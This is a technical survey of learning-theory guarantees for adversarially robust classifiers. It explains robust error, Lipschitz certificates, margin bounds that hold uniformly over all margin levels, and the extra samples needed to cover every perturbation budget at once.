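# Guaranteeing accuracy against every perturbation size at once: what uniform bounds over adversarial budgets promise and what they cost in samples

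## What it means to guarantee accuracy against every perturbation size at once

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier get the input wrong. The change can be too faint to see in an image or hear in a recording. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in robustness guarantees, that such perturbations are easy to compute but rarely arise by chance unless they are large. Accuracy on ordinary test data is therefore a poor guide to accuracy under attack. Testing against known attacks is not enough either, because many defences that withstood the attacks of their day later failed against stronger ones. Researchers are therefore interested in guarantees that hold for every change up to a given size.

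That limit is the adversary's budget, written ξ. Most guarantees hold for a single budget fixed before training begins. But people who deploy a classifier seldom know what budget an attacker will have, and they would rather train first and then get an error bound for any budget they choose. Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that relates performance on a sample to performance on fresh data, covers whether a learner (the person or algorithm that fits the classifier) can have such a bound and how many extra training examples it takes.

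### Budgets and robust error

In the simplest case, there are two classes, labelled +1 and -1. The classifier computes a real-valued score h(x) for an input x and predicts the sign of that score. An adversary with budget ξ may replace x by any x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ξ. What a given budget allows depends on the choice of norm ‖·‖. With the maximum norm, a budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value move by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. With the Euclidean norm, the budget limits the combined change over all pixels, so a large change to one pixel leaves little for the others. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) covers the more general case in which each input has an arbitrary set of permitted replacements.

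The robust error of h at budget ξ is the probability that some permitted change makes the classifier wrong on a fresh example. Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024), in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, define it this way, here in slightly lighter notation:

R(h, ξ) = P( some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ξ has y·h(x′) ≤ 0 )

The probability is over an example (x, y) drawn from the same unknown distribution as the training data. A score of exactly zero counts as a mistake. At ξ = 0 the adversary cannot change the example, so robust error equals ordinary error. Many papers instead report robust accuracy, which is one minus robust error, or the chance that the classifier is right on an example and stays right under every permitted change. Brau and colleagues stress that stability does not imply correctness, since a network can be confidently wrong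 at x and provably remain wrong all around it.

Every example also has a critical budget, which is the smallest budget at which an attack on it can succeed. If the classifier already gets the example wrong, its critical budget is zero. R(h, ξ) is the share of examples whose critical budget is at most ξ. Robust error never falls as the budget grows, because an adversary with budget 0.2 can make every perturbation available to an adversary with budget 0.1, and more.

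A robustness curve plots robust error or accuracy against ξ. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed it as a replacement for measurements at a single budget. Nobody can compute the exact curve for a large network, but it can be bounded from above and below. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, run attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation of each test input. An attack may miss a smaller one, so it gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certificates give a lower bound, because they count an input as safe only when a proof exists. True robust accuracy therefore lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, as *LiST* (2026) sets out.

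### From margin to budget

The margin of an example is its label times its score, y·h(x). It is positive when the prediction is right, and a large margin means the score is far from changing sign. A large margin alone does not show that the input is far from an error, because multiplying every score by a thousand makes every margin a thousand times larger without changing the predictions or their vulnerability to attack.

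What ties the two together is a Lipschitz constant, a number B such that

|h(x′) − h(x)| ≤ B‖x′ − x‖ for all inputs x and x′.

In other words, the score changes by at most B per unit of input change. An adversary with budget ξ can thus move the score by at most ζ = Bξ. This ζ is the score budget, the adversary's power in the units of the classifier's own output. Starting from the margin of the clean input,

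y·h(x′) ≥ y·h(x) − |h(x′) − h(x)| ≥ y·h(x) − Bξ = y·h(x) − ζ.

If the margin exceeds ζ, the right-hand side is positive, and so the classifier is correct at every x′ within the budget. No attack of that size can succeed. With B = 2 and ξ = 0.1, for instance, ζ is 0.2, and an example with margin 0.5 is safe. An example with margin 0.15 may or may not be, since B limits the steepest possible change and the score may be much flatter near that input. Over the whole distribution, this gives

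R(h, ξ) ≤ P( y·h(x) ≤ ζ ).

The right-hand side is the probability that an unperturbed example has a margin of at most ζ. It does not involve the adversary, so a learner can estimate it from training data without constructing attacks. The inequality is somewhat loose because it counts every low-margin example as a failure.

Brau and colleagues give a picture of how much depends on B. Around one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, an ordinary ResNet-56 network has a margin of 10.2, yet the margin falls to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image. (With more than two classes the margin is the right class's lead over its nearest rival, and the conversion picks up a factor of √2 in the Euclidean case.)

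A learner can use any valid upper bound on B instead of the exact constant. The product of the constants of a network's layers is one such bound, but it is usually so loose that the certified budgets are tiny. An estimate that is too low is worse, because it overstates the budget the classifier can withstand. The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an underestimate. Standard attention layers, the core of today's language models, have no finite B over all inputs, so the argument needs a modified architecture or a restriction on the inputs.

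### What a sample can guarantee

The learner sees m training examples, drawn independently from the unknown distribution. Any sample can be unrepresentative, so every guarantee about fresh data comes with a failure probability δ, which is the risk of a misleading sample that the learner is willing to accept.

Consider first a classifier that somebody fixed before looking at the data, and one budget. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

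true robust error ≤ robust error on the sample + √( log(1/δ) / (2m) ).

Solving for m gives the number of examples needed for a given precision. For a gap of one percentage point and δ = 0.05, it is about 15,000, and halving the gap requires four times as many. Such a number is called a sample complexity. Montasser defines it for robust learning as the smallest m at which some learning rule has, on every distribution, a probability of at least 1 − δ of coming within ε of the best robust error in a given class of classifiers.

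Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to a *trained* classifier, because training uses the same sample to choose h that is then used to test it. A classifier that memorises its training set and answers wrongly everywhere else has zero training error, but its true error is one if fresh inputs never repeat training inputs. The usual remedy is to prove uniform convergence, meaning that training averages are close to true averages for all classifiers in the class at once. The guarantee then covers whichever classifier training picks.

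How many examples this takes depends on how flexible the class is. Rademacher complexity measures that flexibility by asking how well the class can fit pure noise. Toss a fair coin for each training example to get random signs σ₁, …, σₘ, find the function in the class H that agrees with them best, and average over many repetitions:

ℜₘ(H) = E[ sup over h in H of (1/m) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Here the sum runs over the m examples, and the expectation is over both the signs and the sample. A class that contains a single function has complexity zero, since that function does not depend on the random signs. A class of ±1-valued functions that can reproduce every pattern of signs has complexity one, and learning from such a class is hopeless without further assumptions. Classes of linear scoring functions lie in between. If the inputs have Euclidean length at most u and the weights at most v, the complexity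 is at most uv/√m, a bound that Bertolace and colleagues use. For u = v = 1 and 10,000 examples, that is 0.01. Uniform bounds are typically the sum of a training average, a capacity term, and a confidence term like the square root above.

### One budget at a time, or every budget at once

Uniform convergence lets the learner choose the classifier after seeing the data. Choosing the perturbation budget after seeing the data raises the same difficulty, and whether a guarantee covers that choice depends on whether "with high probability" comes before or after "for every budget".

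A fixed-budget bound has the form "for each budget, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds". An all-budget bound has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every budget in the range". The two forms differ in the set of samples on which the bound can fail. Under a fixed-budget bound, each budget has its own failure set with probability at most δ, and these sets may differ from one budget to another.

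Suppose a learner has 20 separate guarantees for 20 budgets, each valid with 95% probability. In the worst case, the possible training samples fall into 20 equally likely groups, and the guarantee for the *k*-th budget fails exactly when the sample comes from the *k*-th group. The failures then never overlap, so their probabilities add up to 20 × 5% = 100%, and one of the guarantees is false on every possible sample. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 64%. Real failures probably overlap a good deal, since all 20 guarantees rest on the same sample, but a learner who wants to rely on the overlap has to prove it.

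This matters when someone chooses the budget after seeing the results. A bound fails when its value is too low, so a learner who computes all 20 bounds and reports the most impressive one is more likely to report one that failed. The 95% guarantee for that budget holds only if the learner chose it beforehand.

For finitely many budgets, a simple fix is the union bound, which says that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the learner runs each of the 20 guarantees at failure probability δ/20, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. In the Hoeffding example, log(1/δ) becomes log(20/δ), which for δ = 0.05 doubles the number of examples needed from about 15,000 to about 30,000. Even 1,000 budgets would require only about 50,000 examples, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of budgets.

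A range contains infinitely many budgets, so dividing δ equally among them would leave each with zero. But robust error never decreases as ξ grows, so a bound at one budget also covers every smaller budget, and the learner needs separate guarantees only at a well-chosen list of values. Margin bounds published between 1998 and 2002 used a geometric grid for this purpose, and the 2024 theorem of Bertolace and colleagues applies the same technique to adversarial budgets.

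Monotonicity also makes the idea a little less impressive, because a bound at the largest budget in the range already holds for every budget in it. This requires nothing extra, but it gives the same number at every budget, and that number can be very crude. The figures below illustrate this with certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 test images, for Euclidean budgets. They cover the larger network from *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on large networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant, and an earlier design called AOL.

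| Network | No attack | ξ = 36/255 | ξ = 72/255 | ξ = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |

A learner who knew only LipNeXt's error at the largest budget in the table, 56.7%, would have to quote that figure at every budget, including the smallest, where 26.8% is enough. An all-budget bound is useful because it can give lower errors for smaller budgets. Bertolace and colleagues instead emphasise that a learner who planned for one adversary has no guarantee against a stronger one, whereas an all-budget bound lets the learner state error levels for a whole range of adversaries after training.

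The value of an all-budget bound can rise as the budget shrinks, even though the robust error cannot. This happens because the capacity term in margin-based bounds grows as ζ gets smaller, and it can dominate the bound at very small budgets. The learner may then quote the bound's value at a larger budget, since the robust error there is at least as high. The learner makes this choice too after seeing the data, so it is valid only because the bound holds at all budgets simultaneously.

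### Certifying a classifier is different from having the best one

An all-budget bound gives a guaranteed error level at every budget for whatever classifier the learner has trained. That classifier may not be the best available at each budget, and often no single classifier is. In the table, LipNeXt leads without an attack and at the two smaller budgets, while AOL leads at the largest. An all-budget bound could certify both networks, but a user would still have to decide which budgets matter.

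*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) proves that the robust-error curves of two classifiers can cross in any pattern. For any two finite lists of positive budgets with no value in common, there is a data distribution with two classifiers such that one has the lower robust error at every budget on the first list and the other has the lower robust error at every budget on the second. Both classifiers are perfect on unperturbed data. Rankings of real defences also change with the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the Euclidean budget for 20 CIFAR-10 models, 17 of them moved by at least five places.

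For ImageNet, a much larger image collection, *LipNeXt* trains separate networks for the budgets 36/255 and 1, because the second is about seven times as large as the first. The best network for the small budget reaches 57.0% accuracy without an attack and 41.2% certified accuracy at that budget. The best network for the large budget reaches 41.0% without an attack and 22.4% certified accuracy at its own budget.

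## 1998 to 2002: error bounds that hold for every margin

The technique behind all-budget bounds comes from work on ordinary classification, without an adversary. During the 1990s, researchers saw several kinds of classifier make far fewer mistakes on new data than theory could explain, and large margins seemed to be part of the reason. But a guarantee based on margins needs a margin level θ, and the useful value of θ depends on the scores that training produces. The learner therefore knows which θ to use only after seeing the data, as with a perturbation budget.

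### Classifiers that did too well for their size

Theorists at the time measured the complexity of a class of classifiers by its VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), the largest number of points that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. With VC dimension V and m training examples, training error and true error differ by at most roughly √(V log m / m). *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (Bartlett, 1998) starts from the fact that, for neural networks, such results require the number of examples to grow at least linearly with the number of adjustable weights. In practice, though, networks often worked well with far fewer examples than weights.

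Boosting was even more puzzling. A boosting algorithm trains many simple classifiers in sequence, focuses each on the examples that earlier ones misclassified, and combines them in a weighted vote. In *Boosting the Margin* (1998), Schapire, Freund and colleagues ran AdaBoost with decision trees on a letter-recognition benchmark. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. After five trees, the vote made no mistakes on the training set and had a test error of 8.4%. After a thousand trees, the combined classifier had more than two million nodes, and its test error had fallen to 3.1%. VC-dimension analysis predicted that the error would eventually rise as the vote grew. That analysis gives no useful bound for the class of all weighted votes, because the VC dimension of this class is typically infinite, as Koltchinskii, Panchenko and Lozano point out in *Bounding the generalization error of convex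 combinations of classifiers*.

Training error was zero after five trees, but the margins kept improving as more were added. An example's margin is the share of the voting weight on the right label minus the largest share on any wrong one. The proportion of training examples with a margin below 0.5 fell from about 7.7% after five trees to zero after 100.

### The first margin bounds

Bartlett replaced the VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension, which counts only points that the class can label in every way with a gap of at least θ. A two-layer network with unlimited units can have an infinite VC dimension and still have a finite fat-shattering dimension at every θ if its weights are small. His bound on the true error is the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong or scores below θ in absolute value, plus a term that depends on the fat-shattering dimension at scale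 θ/16. In a short version, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than...*, the learner has to fix θ before seeing the data. Bartlett writes there that this "seems unnatural" because the right value depends on the examples. He adds that the bound in the full paper holds uniformly over all values of θ.

Schapire and colleagues had uniformity over θ from the start. Write V for the VC dimension of the simple classifiers that take part in the vote. Then, in the form that Koltchinskii and colleagues give, with probability at least 1 − δ every weighted vote h and every θ > 0 satisfy

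P( y·h(x) ≤ 0 ) ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most θ) + (C/√m) · √( V log²(m/V)/θ² + log(1/δ) )

for some constant C. The number of voters does not appear, so adding trees cannot hurt the bound as long as the margins hold up.

Their proof already covers every θ. It approximates the weighted vote with an equal vote among N simple classifiers, drawn at random in proportion to their weights. If N is large compared with 1/θ², the two votes agree closely on most examples. An average of N votes of ±1 can take only N + 1 values, so only N + 1 values of θ need separate treatment. The right N depends on θ, so the proof covers all N by giving each a failure probability of δ/(N(N+1)), which adds up to δ. The extra terms this introduces are absorbed by larger ones, so no log-log term appears in the result.

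Schapire and colleagues call their own bounds very loose. With a million possible base classifiers and θ = 1/8, the extra term in their bound for finite classes is about 1.3 for 10,000 training examples, which makes the bound useless because a probability cannot exceed 1, and about 0.45 for 100,000. There was also evidence against the margin explanation of boosting. Leo Breiman built an algorithm called arc-gv that reached uniformly higher margins than AdaBoost but, according to *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, did worse on test data in almost every case. This is consistent with the theorem because the bound also has a capacity term, and higher margins don't help if the learner gets them by using more complex voters. But margins alone are a poor predictor of which of two classifiers is better.

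Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved the corresponding result for linear classifiers in 1999. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025), which settles the exact trade-off for this class, states their result as follows. If inputs and weights have Euclidean length at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true error of every linear classifier is at most the share of the m training examples with margin at most θ, plus a constant times √( ln²(m)/(θ²m) + ln(e/δ)/m ). If every training example has margin at least θ, the square root disappears and the bound shrinks much faster with m. Neither bound depends on the number of input dimensions.

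### A bound for one ramp

In *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers* (2002), Koltchinskii and Panchenko gave a shorter proof of such results, starting from a single loss function. Their proof also shows separately how much the error bound grows when it has to cover every margin.

The ramp loss of width θ is 1 for margins up to 0, falls in a straight line, and is 0 from margin θ onwards:

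φ_θ(u) = 1 if u ≤ 0;  1 − u/θ if 0 < u < θ;  0 if u ≥ θ.

Every mistake has ramp loss 1, so the true error of a classifier is at most its expected ramp loss. Only examples with margin below θ have any ramp loss, so the average ramp loss on the training set is at most the share of training examples with margin at most θ. The ramp has an advantage over a plain count of mistakes because it has no jump. Its slope is at most 1/θ, so a small change in the score makes only a small change in the loss.

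What remains is to compare the expected ramp loss with the training average, for all h in the class H together. Consider the largest gap between the two over all h. Replacing one training example moves this gap by at most 1/m, and a standard concentration inequality then shows that the gap exceeds its own expected value by more than t/√m with probability at most e^(−2t²). Symmetrization, which compares the sample with an imaginary second one, bounds the expected gap by twice the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses. A contraction inequality takes the last step from the losses back to the scores. Because the slope is at most 1/θ, the losses have a complexity of at most 2/θ times that of the scores. The labels drop out, since a random sign multiplied by a label of ±1 is still a random sign. Together this gives, for one θ that the learner fixes in advance, and for all h in H,

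P( y·h(x) ≤ 0 ) ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ φ_θ(yᵢh(xᵢ)) + (4/θ) ℜₘ(H) + t/√m

with probability at least 1 − e^(−2t²). (Koltchinskii and Panchenko take the absolute value of the random-sign sum in their definition of ℜₘ. This makes no difference for a class that contains −h whenever it contains h.)

### Covering a list of losses

Now suppose the learner wants to choose among infinitely many losses φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … after seeing the data. As with a range of budgets, equal shares of the failure probability would all be zero, but unequal shares work. In the k-th bound, Koltchinskii and Panchenko replace t by t + √(log k). This loosens that bound by √(log k / m), and its failure probability drops to

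e^(−2(t + √(log k))²) ≤ e^(−2t²) · e^(−2 log k) = e^(−2t²) / k².

The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, about 1.64. The probability that any bound on the list fails is therefore at most 2e^(−2t²), which is only twice the value at the start of the list. This is their Theorem 1. Let each φₖ be a loss that is at least 1 on mistakes and never negative, and let its slope be at most Lₖ. Then with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2t²), every h in H satisfies

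P( y·h(x) ≤ 0 ) ≤ inf over k ≥ 1 of [ (1/m) Σᵢ φₖ(yᵢh(xᵢ)) + 4Lₖ ℜₘ(H) + √(log k / m) ] + t/√m.

The second half of the theorem replaces the random signs with standard normal variables, the constant 4 with √(2π) (about 2.5), and the last term with (t + 2)/√m.

Losses early in the list add almost nothing to the error bound, and the first adds nothing because log 1 = 0. The millionth adds only √(13.8/m), or 0.037 for m = 10,000 examples. These additions are small because each bound's failure probability falls exponentially in the square of the slack, so a little more slack cuts the failure probability for the kth loss by a factor of k². The learner must fix the order of the list beforehand.

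### From the list to every margin

A list is still countable, and the margin level θ can be any number in (0, 1]. Koltchinskii and Panchenko put the list on a geometric grid, θₖ = 2^(−k), so that the widths are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Any θ in (0, 1] lies in exactly one interval (θₖ, θₖ₋₁], and the learner rounds it down to θₖ. Each part of the bound at θₖ then compares with the same part at θ:

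- A narrower ramp lies below a wider one, so the average ramp loss at θₖ is at most the average at θ.
- Since θ is at most 2θₖ, the factor 4/θₖ is at most 8/θ.
- The position on the list is k = log₂(1/θₖ), which is at most log₂(2/θ). So √(log k) is at most √(log log₂(2/θ)).

The last line is the origin of the log-log term. The grid needs only about log₂(1/θ) steps to get down to θ, and the cost of reaching the k-th step is the logarithm of k, hence a logarithm of a logarithm. The result is Theorem 2, here for the ramp loss. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2t²), every h in H satisfies

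P( y·h(x) ≤ 0 ) ≤ inf over θ in (0, 1] of [ (1/m) Σᵢ φ_θ(yᵢh(xᵢ)) + (8/θ) ℜₘ(H) + √( log log₂(2/θ) / m ) ] + t/√m.

In the paper, φ can be any nonnegative, nonincreasing function that is at least 1 on mistakes and has a finite Lipschitz constant L(φ). The function φ(u/θ) then replaces the ramp, and the capacity factor is 8L(φ)/θ. In the version with normal variables, the factor is 2√(2π)L(φ)/θ, and the last term is again (t + 2)/√m.

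For example, θ = 0.3 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, so k = 2 and the learner uses the bound for width 0.25, which has a capacity factor of 4/0.25 = 16. Fixing 0.3 in advance would have given a factor of 13.3, while the general formula 8/θ gives 26.7. The formula is somewhat too high for most values of θ because it is based on the worst position within an interval.

Rounding is valid because the left-hand side, the ordinary error, does not depend on θ. Every bound on the list therefore bounds the same number, so the learner can use whichever is convenient and needs to compare only the right-hand sides. If the left-hand side were instead the probability of a margin of at most θ, a bound at 0.25 would be no use at θ = 0.3, because it would leave out the examples with margins between 0.25 and 0.3. Robust error does depend on the budget, so extending the argument to adversaries requires care at this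 step.

The table shows the log-log term for 10,000 training examples. The last column gives the capacity term (8/θ)ℜₘ(H) for linear scores with inputs and weights of length at most 1, where ℜₘ(H) is at most 0.01.

| Margin level θ | Grid step k | log log₂(2/θ) | Log-log term | Capacity term, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.46 | 0.012 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 2.03 | 0.014 | 8 |
| 0.0001 | 14 | 2.66 | 0.016 | 800 |

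From the first row to the last, θ shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the log-log term grows by about a third, and the capacity term grows by a factor of 1,000. An error bound above 1 is useless, and in this example the capacity term pushes the bound above 1 long before the log-log term matters.

The same method gives a lower bound on the true error, and the two bounds together limit the gap between training error and true error. With probability at least 1 − 4e^(−2t²), the gap for every h is at most the share of training examples with |h(x)| ≤ θ, plus the capacity and log-log terms at θ, plus t/√m, for whichever θ makes this total smallest. Training error is therefore a good estimate of true error when few training examples lie close to the decision boundary.

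### What the new route gained

For votes, the bound improves because a weighted average cannot match random signs better than its best member does. The class of all weighted votes therefore has the same Rademacher complexity as the class of single voters, so a vote of a thousand trees has the same capacity term as one tree. If the voters have VC dimension V, that term is a constant times √(V/m)/θ, which is smaller than the term in Schapire and colleagues' bound by a factor of log(m/V).

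For neural networks the difference is larger. Suppose a network has l layers, the absolute values of the weights into each unit sum to at most A, and each unit's response function has Lipschitz constant L. Bartlett's bound had a factor of order (AL)^(l(l+1)/2) and depended on the margin θ as 1/θ^l. Koltchinskii and Panchenko reduced the factor to (AL)^l and the margin dependence to 1/θ. For three layers, the sixth power of AL becomes the third, and 1/θ³ becomes 1/θ.

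### The grid factor and the margin factor

Two constants in Theorem 2 look open to improvement. One is the 8, which is twice the 4 in the bound for a single ramp. The doubling comes entirely from rounding on a grid with ratio 2. Koltchinskii and Panchenko remark that the 8 can be 4γ for any grid ratio γ > 1, with minor changes in the logarithmic term. A finer grid takes more steps to reach a given θ, but the number of steps enters the bound only through its logarithm. With γ = 1.1, the level θ = 0.1 is at step 25 instead of step 4. This clearly tightens the bound in the table's example, where the capacity term falls from 0.8 to 0.44 and the log-log term rises from 0.012 to 0.018.

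They add that the ratio between neighbouring values can even tend to 1 as θ tends to 0. The grid θₖ = e^(−√k) is one example. Here log k is 2 log log(1/θₖ), so the quantity under the square root is still a double logarithm.

Koltchinskii and Panchenko prove that, in general, the factor 1/θ cannot be replaced by one that grows more slowly as θ shrinks. In their example, an input is an infinite sequence whose k-th entry is a fair random sign divided by √(2 log(k+1)). The k-th function in the class returns the k-th entry, and a positive value counts as correct, so every function is wrong exactly half the time. The class is infinite, but the entries shrink fast enough that its Rademacher complexity is at most a constant divided by √m.

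Some of these functions will classify any given sample perfectly by chance. A given function is right on all of 100 training examples with probability 2^(−100), so at least one of the first 10 · 2^100 functions almost certainly is. The entries that far along have size 0.084, so this function has a margin of at least 0.084 on every training example. For larger samples, the corresponding margin is about 0.85/√m. At that margin, a capacity term of the form ℜₘ(H)/θ stays roughly constant as m grows, so the bound can still allow for the true error of one half. With ℜₘ(H)/√θ instead, the term would tend to zero, and the bound would guarantee almost perfect accuracy for a function that is wrong half the time. The probability of such a failure tends to 1 as the sample grows.

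This is a worst case over classes, and for smaller classes the bound does improve. Koltchinskii and Panchenko measure size here by entropy, the logarithm of the number of balls of radius u that it takes to cover the class, and suppose that it grows no faster than u^(−α) for some α between 0 and 2. If a classifier makes no training mistakes and its smallest training margin is θ, its true error is then with high probability at most a constant times

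1 / ( m^(2/(2+α)) · θ^(2α/(2+α)) ).

Ignoring constants, for m = 10,000 and θ = 0.1 this is 0.1 when α is 2 and 0.01 when α is 1. For voting, α = 2(V − 1)/V, so the gain is substantial only if the voters are very simple. The constants from the proof are too large to be useful, but a constant of 1 worked rather well in the authors' experiments with AdaBoost.

### Comparing whole margin distributions

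Theorem 2 bounds one number, the probability of a margin of at most 0. Koltchinskii and Panchenko also ask how well the training sample reproduces the whole distribution of margins. For a classifier h, let F(s) be the true probability of a margin of at most s, and let F̂(s) be the share of training examples with such a margin. The Lévy distance between them is the smallest slack ε (strictly, the infimum) for which, at every threshold s,

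F(s) ≤ F̂(s + ε) + ε  and  F̂(s) ≤ F(s + ε) + ε.

A Lévy distance of ε allows an error of up to ε in the threshold as well as in the probability. If one distribution has all its margins at 0.500 and another has them all at 0.501, their cumulative distribution functions differ by 1 at the threshold s = 0.5005, but their Lévy distance is 0.001.

If all scores lie between −M and M, the Lévy distance exceeds

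2 √( ℜₘ(H) + M/√m ) + t/√m

for some h in H with probability at most e^(−2t²). The proof slides the ramp along so that it starts at s instead of 0. All the thresholds s go into the class of losses from the outset, at the price of the M/√m term, and no grid is necessary. A ramp of width θ leads to an error of θ in the threshold and an error of about 4(ℜₘ(H) + M/√m)/θ in the probability. The best width makes the two equal, and this produces the outer square root.

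That square root makes convergence slow. For a uniformly bounded class whose averages converge at the usual 1/√m rate, the Lévy distance shrinks like m^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many examples. For the linear scores above, the main term is 0.28 with 10,000 examples and 0.09 with a million. Under the entropy condition, the rate improves to m^(−1/(2+α)), which approaches m^(−1/2) for very small classes. Both rates are optimal, because the random-sign example attains m^(−1/4) and a variant with entries of size (2 log(k+1))^(−1/α) attains the faster rate for each α.

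The paper also shows exactly when the distance tends to zero for every classifier in the class at once. For bounded scores, this happens with probability one if and only if the class is Glivenko–Cantelli, meaning that sample averages of the scores converge to their true means uniformly over the class. For unbounded classes, a single integrable function must also dominate all the scores after their means are subtracted.

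This equivalence requires slack in the threshold. Linear functions on the unit ball of an infinite-dimensional space can form a Glivenko–Cantelli class even when the largest vertical gap between F and F̂ does not converge to zero. The slack does little harm for adversarial budgets. Robust error at budget ξ is at most F(Bξ), so a Lévy distance of ε bounds it by F̂(Bξ + ε) + ε for all budgets at once, though only at the slow rate.

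### The textbook form

Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar (2012), in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, present the grid argument with smaller constants. It is Theorem 5.9 in the book's second edition. Fix any r > 0. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, all h in H and all θ in (0, r] satisfy

P( y·h(x) ≤ 0 ) ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ φ_θ(yᵢh(xᵢ)) + (4/θ) ℜₘ(H) + √( log log₂(2r/θ) / m ) + √( log(2/δ) / (2m) ).

The capacity factor is 4/θ instead of 8/θ because the book defines Rademacher complexity without the absolute value, which avoids a factor of 2 in the contraction step. The grid is now r/2, r/4, r/8 and so on, so the theorem also covers classifiers whose margins exceed 1. The learner still has to choose r before seeing the data, but choosing a large r adds little to the bound. At θ = 0.1 with 10,000 examples, raising r from 1 to 100 increases the log-log term from 0.012 to 0.015.

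## 2018 to 2026: how many samples robustness needs at one fixed budget

Margin bounds limit the ordinary error of a classifier. From 2018, researchers asked how many more examples a learner needs when an adversary with a single known budget ξ attacks the classifier. Their answers are the baseline for all-budget bounds, because any extra examples needed to cover every budget are added to those needed to cover one.

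### A Gaussian example

Neural networks trained on attacked images often withstand attacks on their training images but fail under the same attacks on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) asked whether robustness takes more examples. They studied two classes drawn from spherical Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, where μ has length √d and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4). Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, summarize the result as showing that ordinary learning needs a constant number of examples in any dimension, while robust learning needs at least on the order of √d/log d.

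A calculation with a simple learner shows where the gap comes from. Let every coordinate of μ be 1 or −1. The learner averages yᵢxᵢ over its m training examples to get the weights w of a linear classifier. Each weight is then the right value plus noise of standard deviation σ/√m. On a fresh example the margin is about d on average, and the noise in w hardly changes this because errors in different coordinates cancel. But an adversary who may change every coordinate of the example by ξ can choose the damaging direction for each, which lowers the margin by ξ times the sum of the absolute weights, and in that sum the errors add up.

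The table gives typical error rates of this learner for d = 10,000 and σ = 5.

| Training examples | No attack | ξ = 0.25 | ξ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | about 53% | almost 100% |
| 4 | below 0.001% | 0.03% | about 70% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | 0.4% |

The attack stops working once ξσ/√m is small compared with 1, so m must grow like ξ²σ², which is proportional to ξ²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learner needs this growth, up to a factor of log d. The constants are small here. Ten examples are plenty for robustness even in 10,000 dimensions, though one is enough for ordinary accuracy.

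The gap depends on how easy these two clouds are to tell apart. On the worst distributions, linear classifiers need on the order of d examples even without an adversary. According to *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal showed in 2018 that the same order of examples, up to logarithmic factors, is enough when the adversary can move inputs within a ball of fixed radius. In the Gaussian example, then, the ordinary learner needs fewer examples because the clouds are easy to tell apart, and the adversary removes that advantage.

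### How the budget enters the capacity term

Uniform convergence gives a fixed-budget bound if the learner replaces each margin with its worst value under attack. For linear scores h(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ this value has a simple form:

min over permitted x′ of y⟨w, x′⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ − ξ‖w‖\*

Here ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights. It is the Euclidean length if the budget is Euclidean, and the sum of the absolute weights if the budget limits each coordinate separately. Adversarial Rademacher complexity is the Rademacher complexity of these worst-case margins. Write ℜₘ(H, ξ) for it. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

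R(h, ξ) ≤ (average ramp loss of the worst-case training margins) + (2/θ) ℜₘ(H, ξ) + √( log(1/δ) / (2m) )

for one ramp width θ and one budget ξ that the learner fixes in advance.

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2019), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, bounded this complexity for budgets in the maximum norm. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended and sharpened the result. Suppose that the weights have p-norm at most v and that the budget limits the r-norm of the change. (The 2-norm is Euclidean length, the ∞-norm is the largest coordinate, and the 1-norm is the sum of absolute values.) Then

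ℜₘ(H, ξ) ≤ ℜₘ(H) + ξ · v · max(1, d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p)) / (2√m).

The extra term comes from the penalty ξ‖w‖\* in the definition of the complexity. The penalty is the same for all m examples, so it multiplies the sum of the random signs. The positive part of that sum is at most √m/2 on average, and dividing by m gives at most 1/(2√m). The power of d is the largest ratio between the dual norm and the p-norm.

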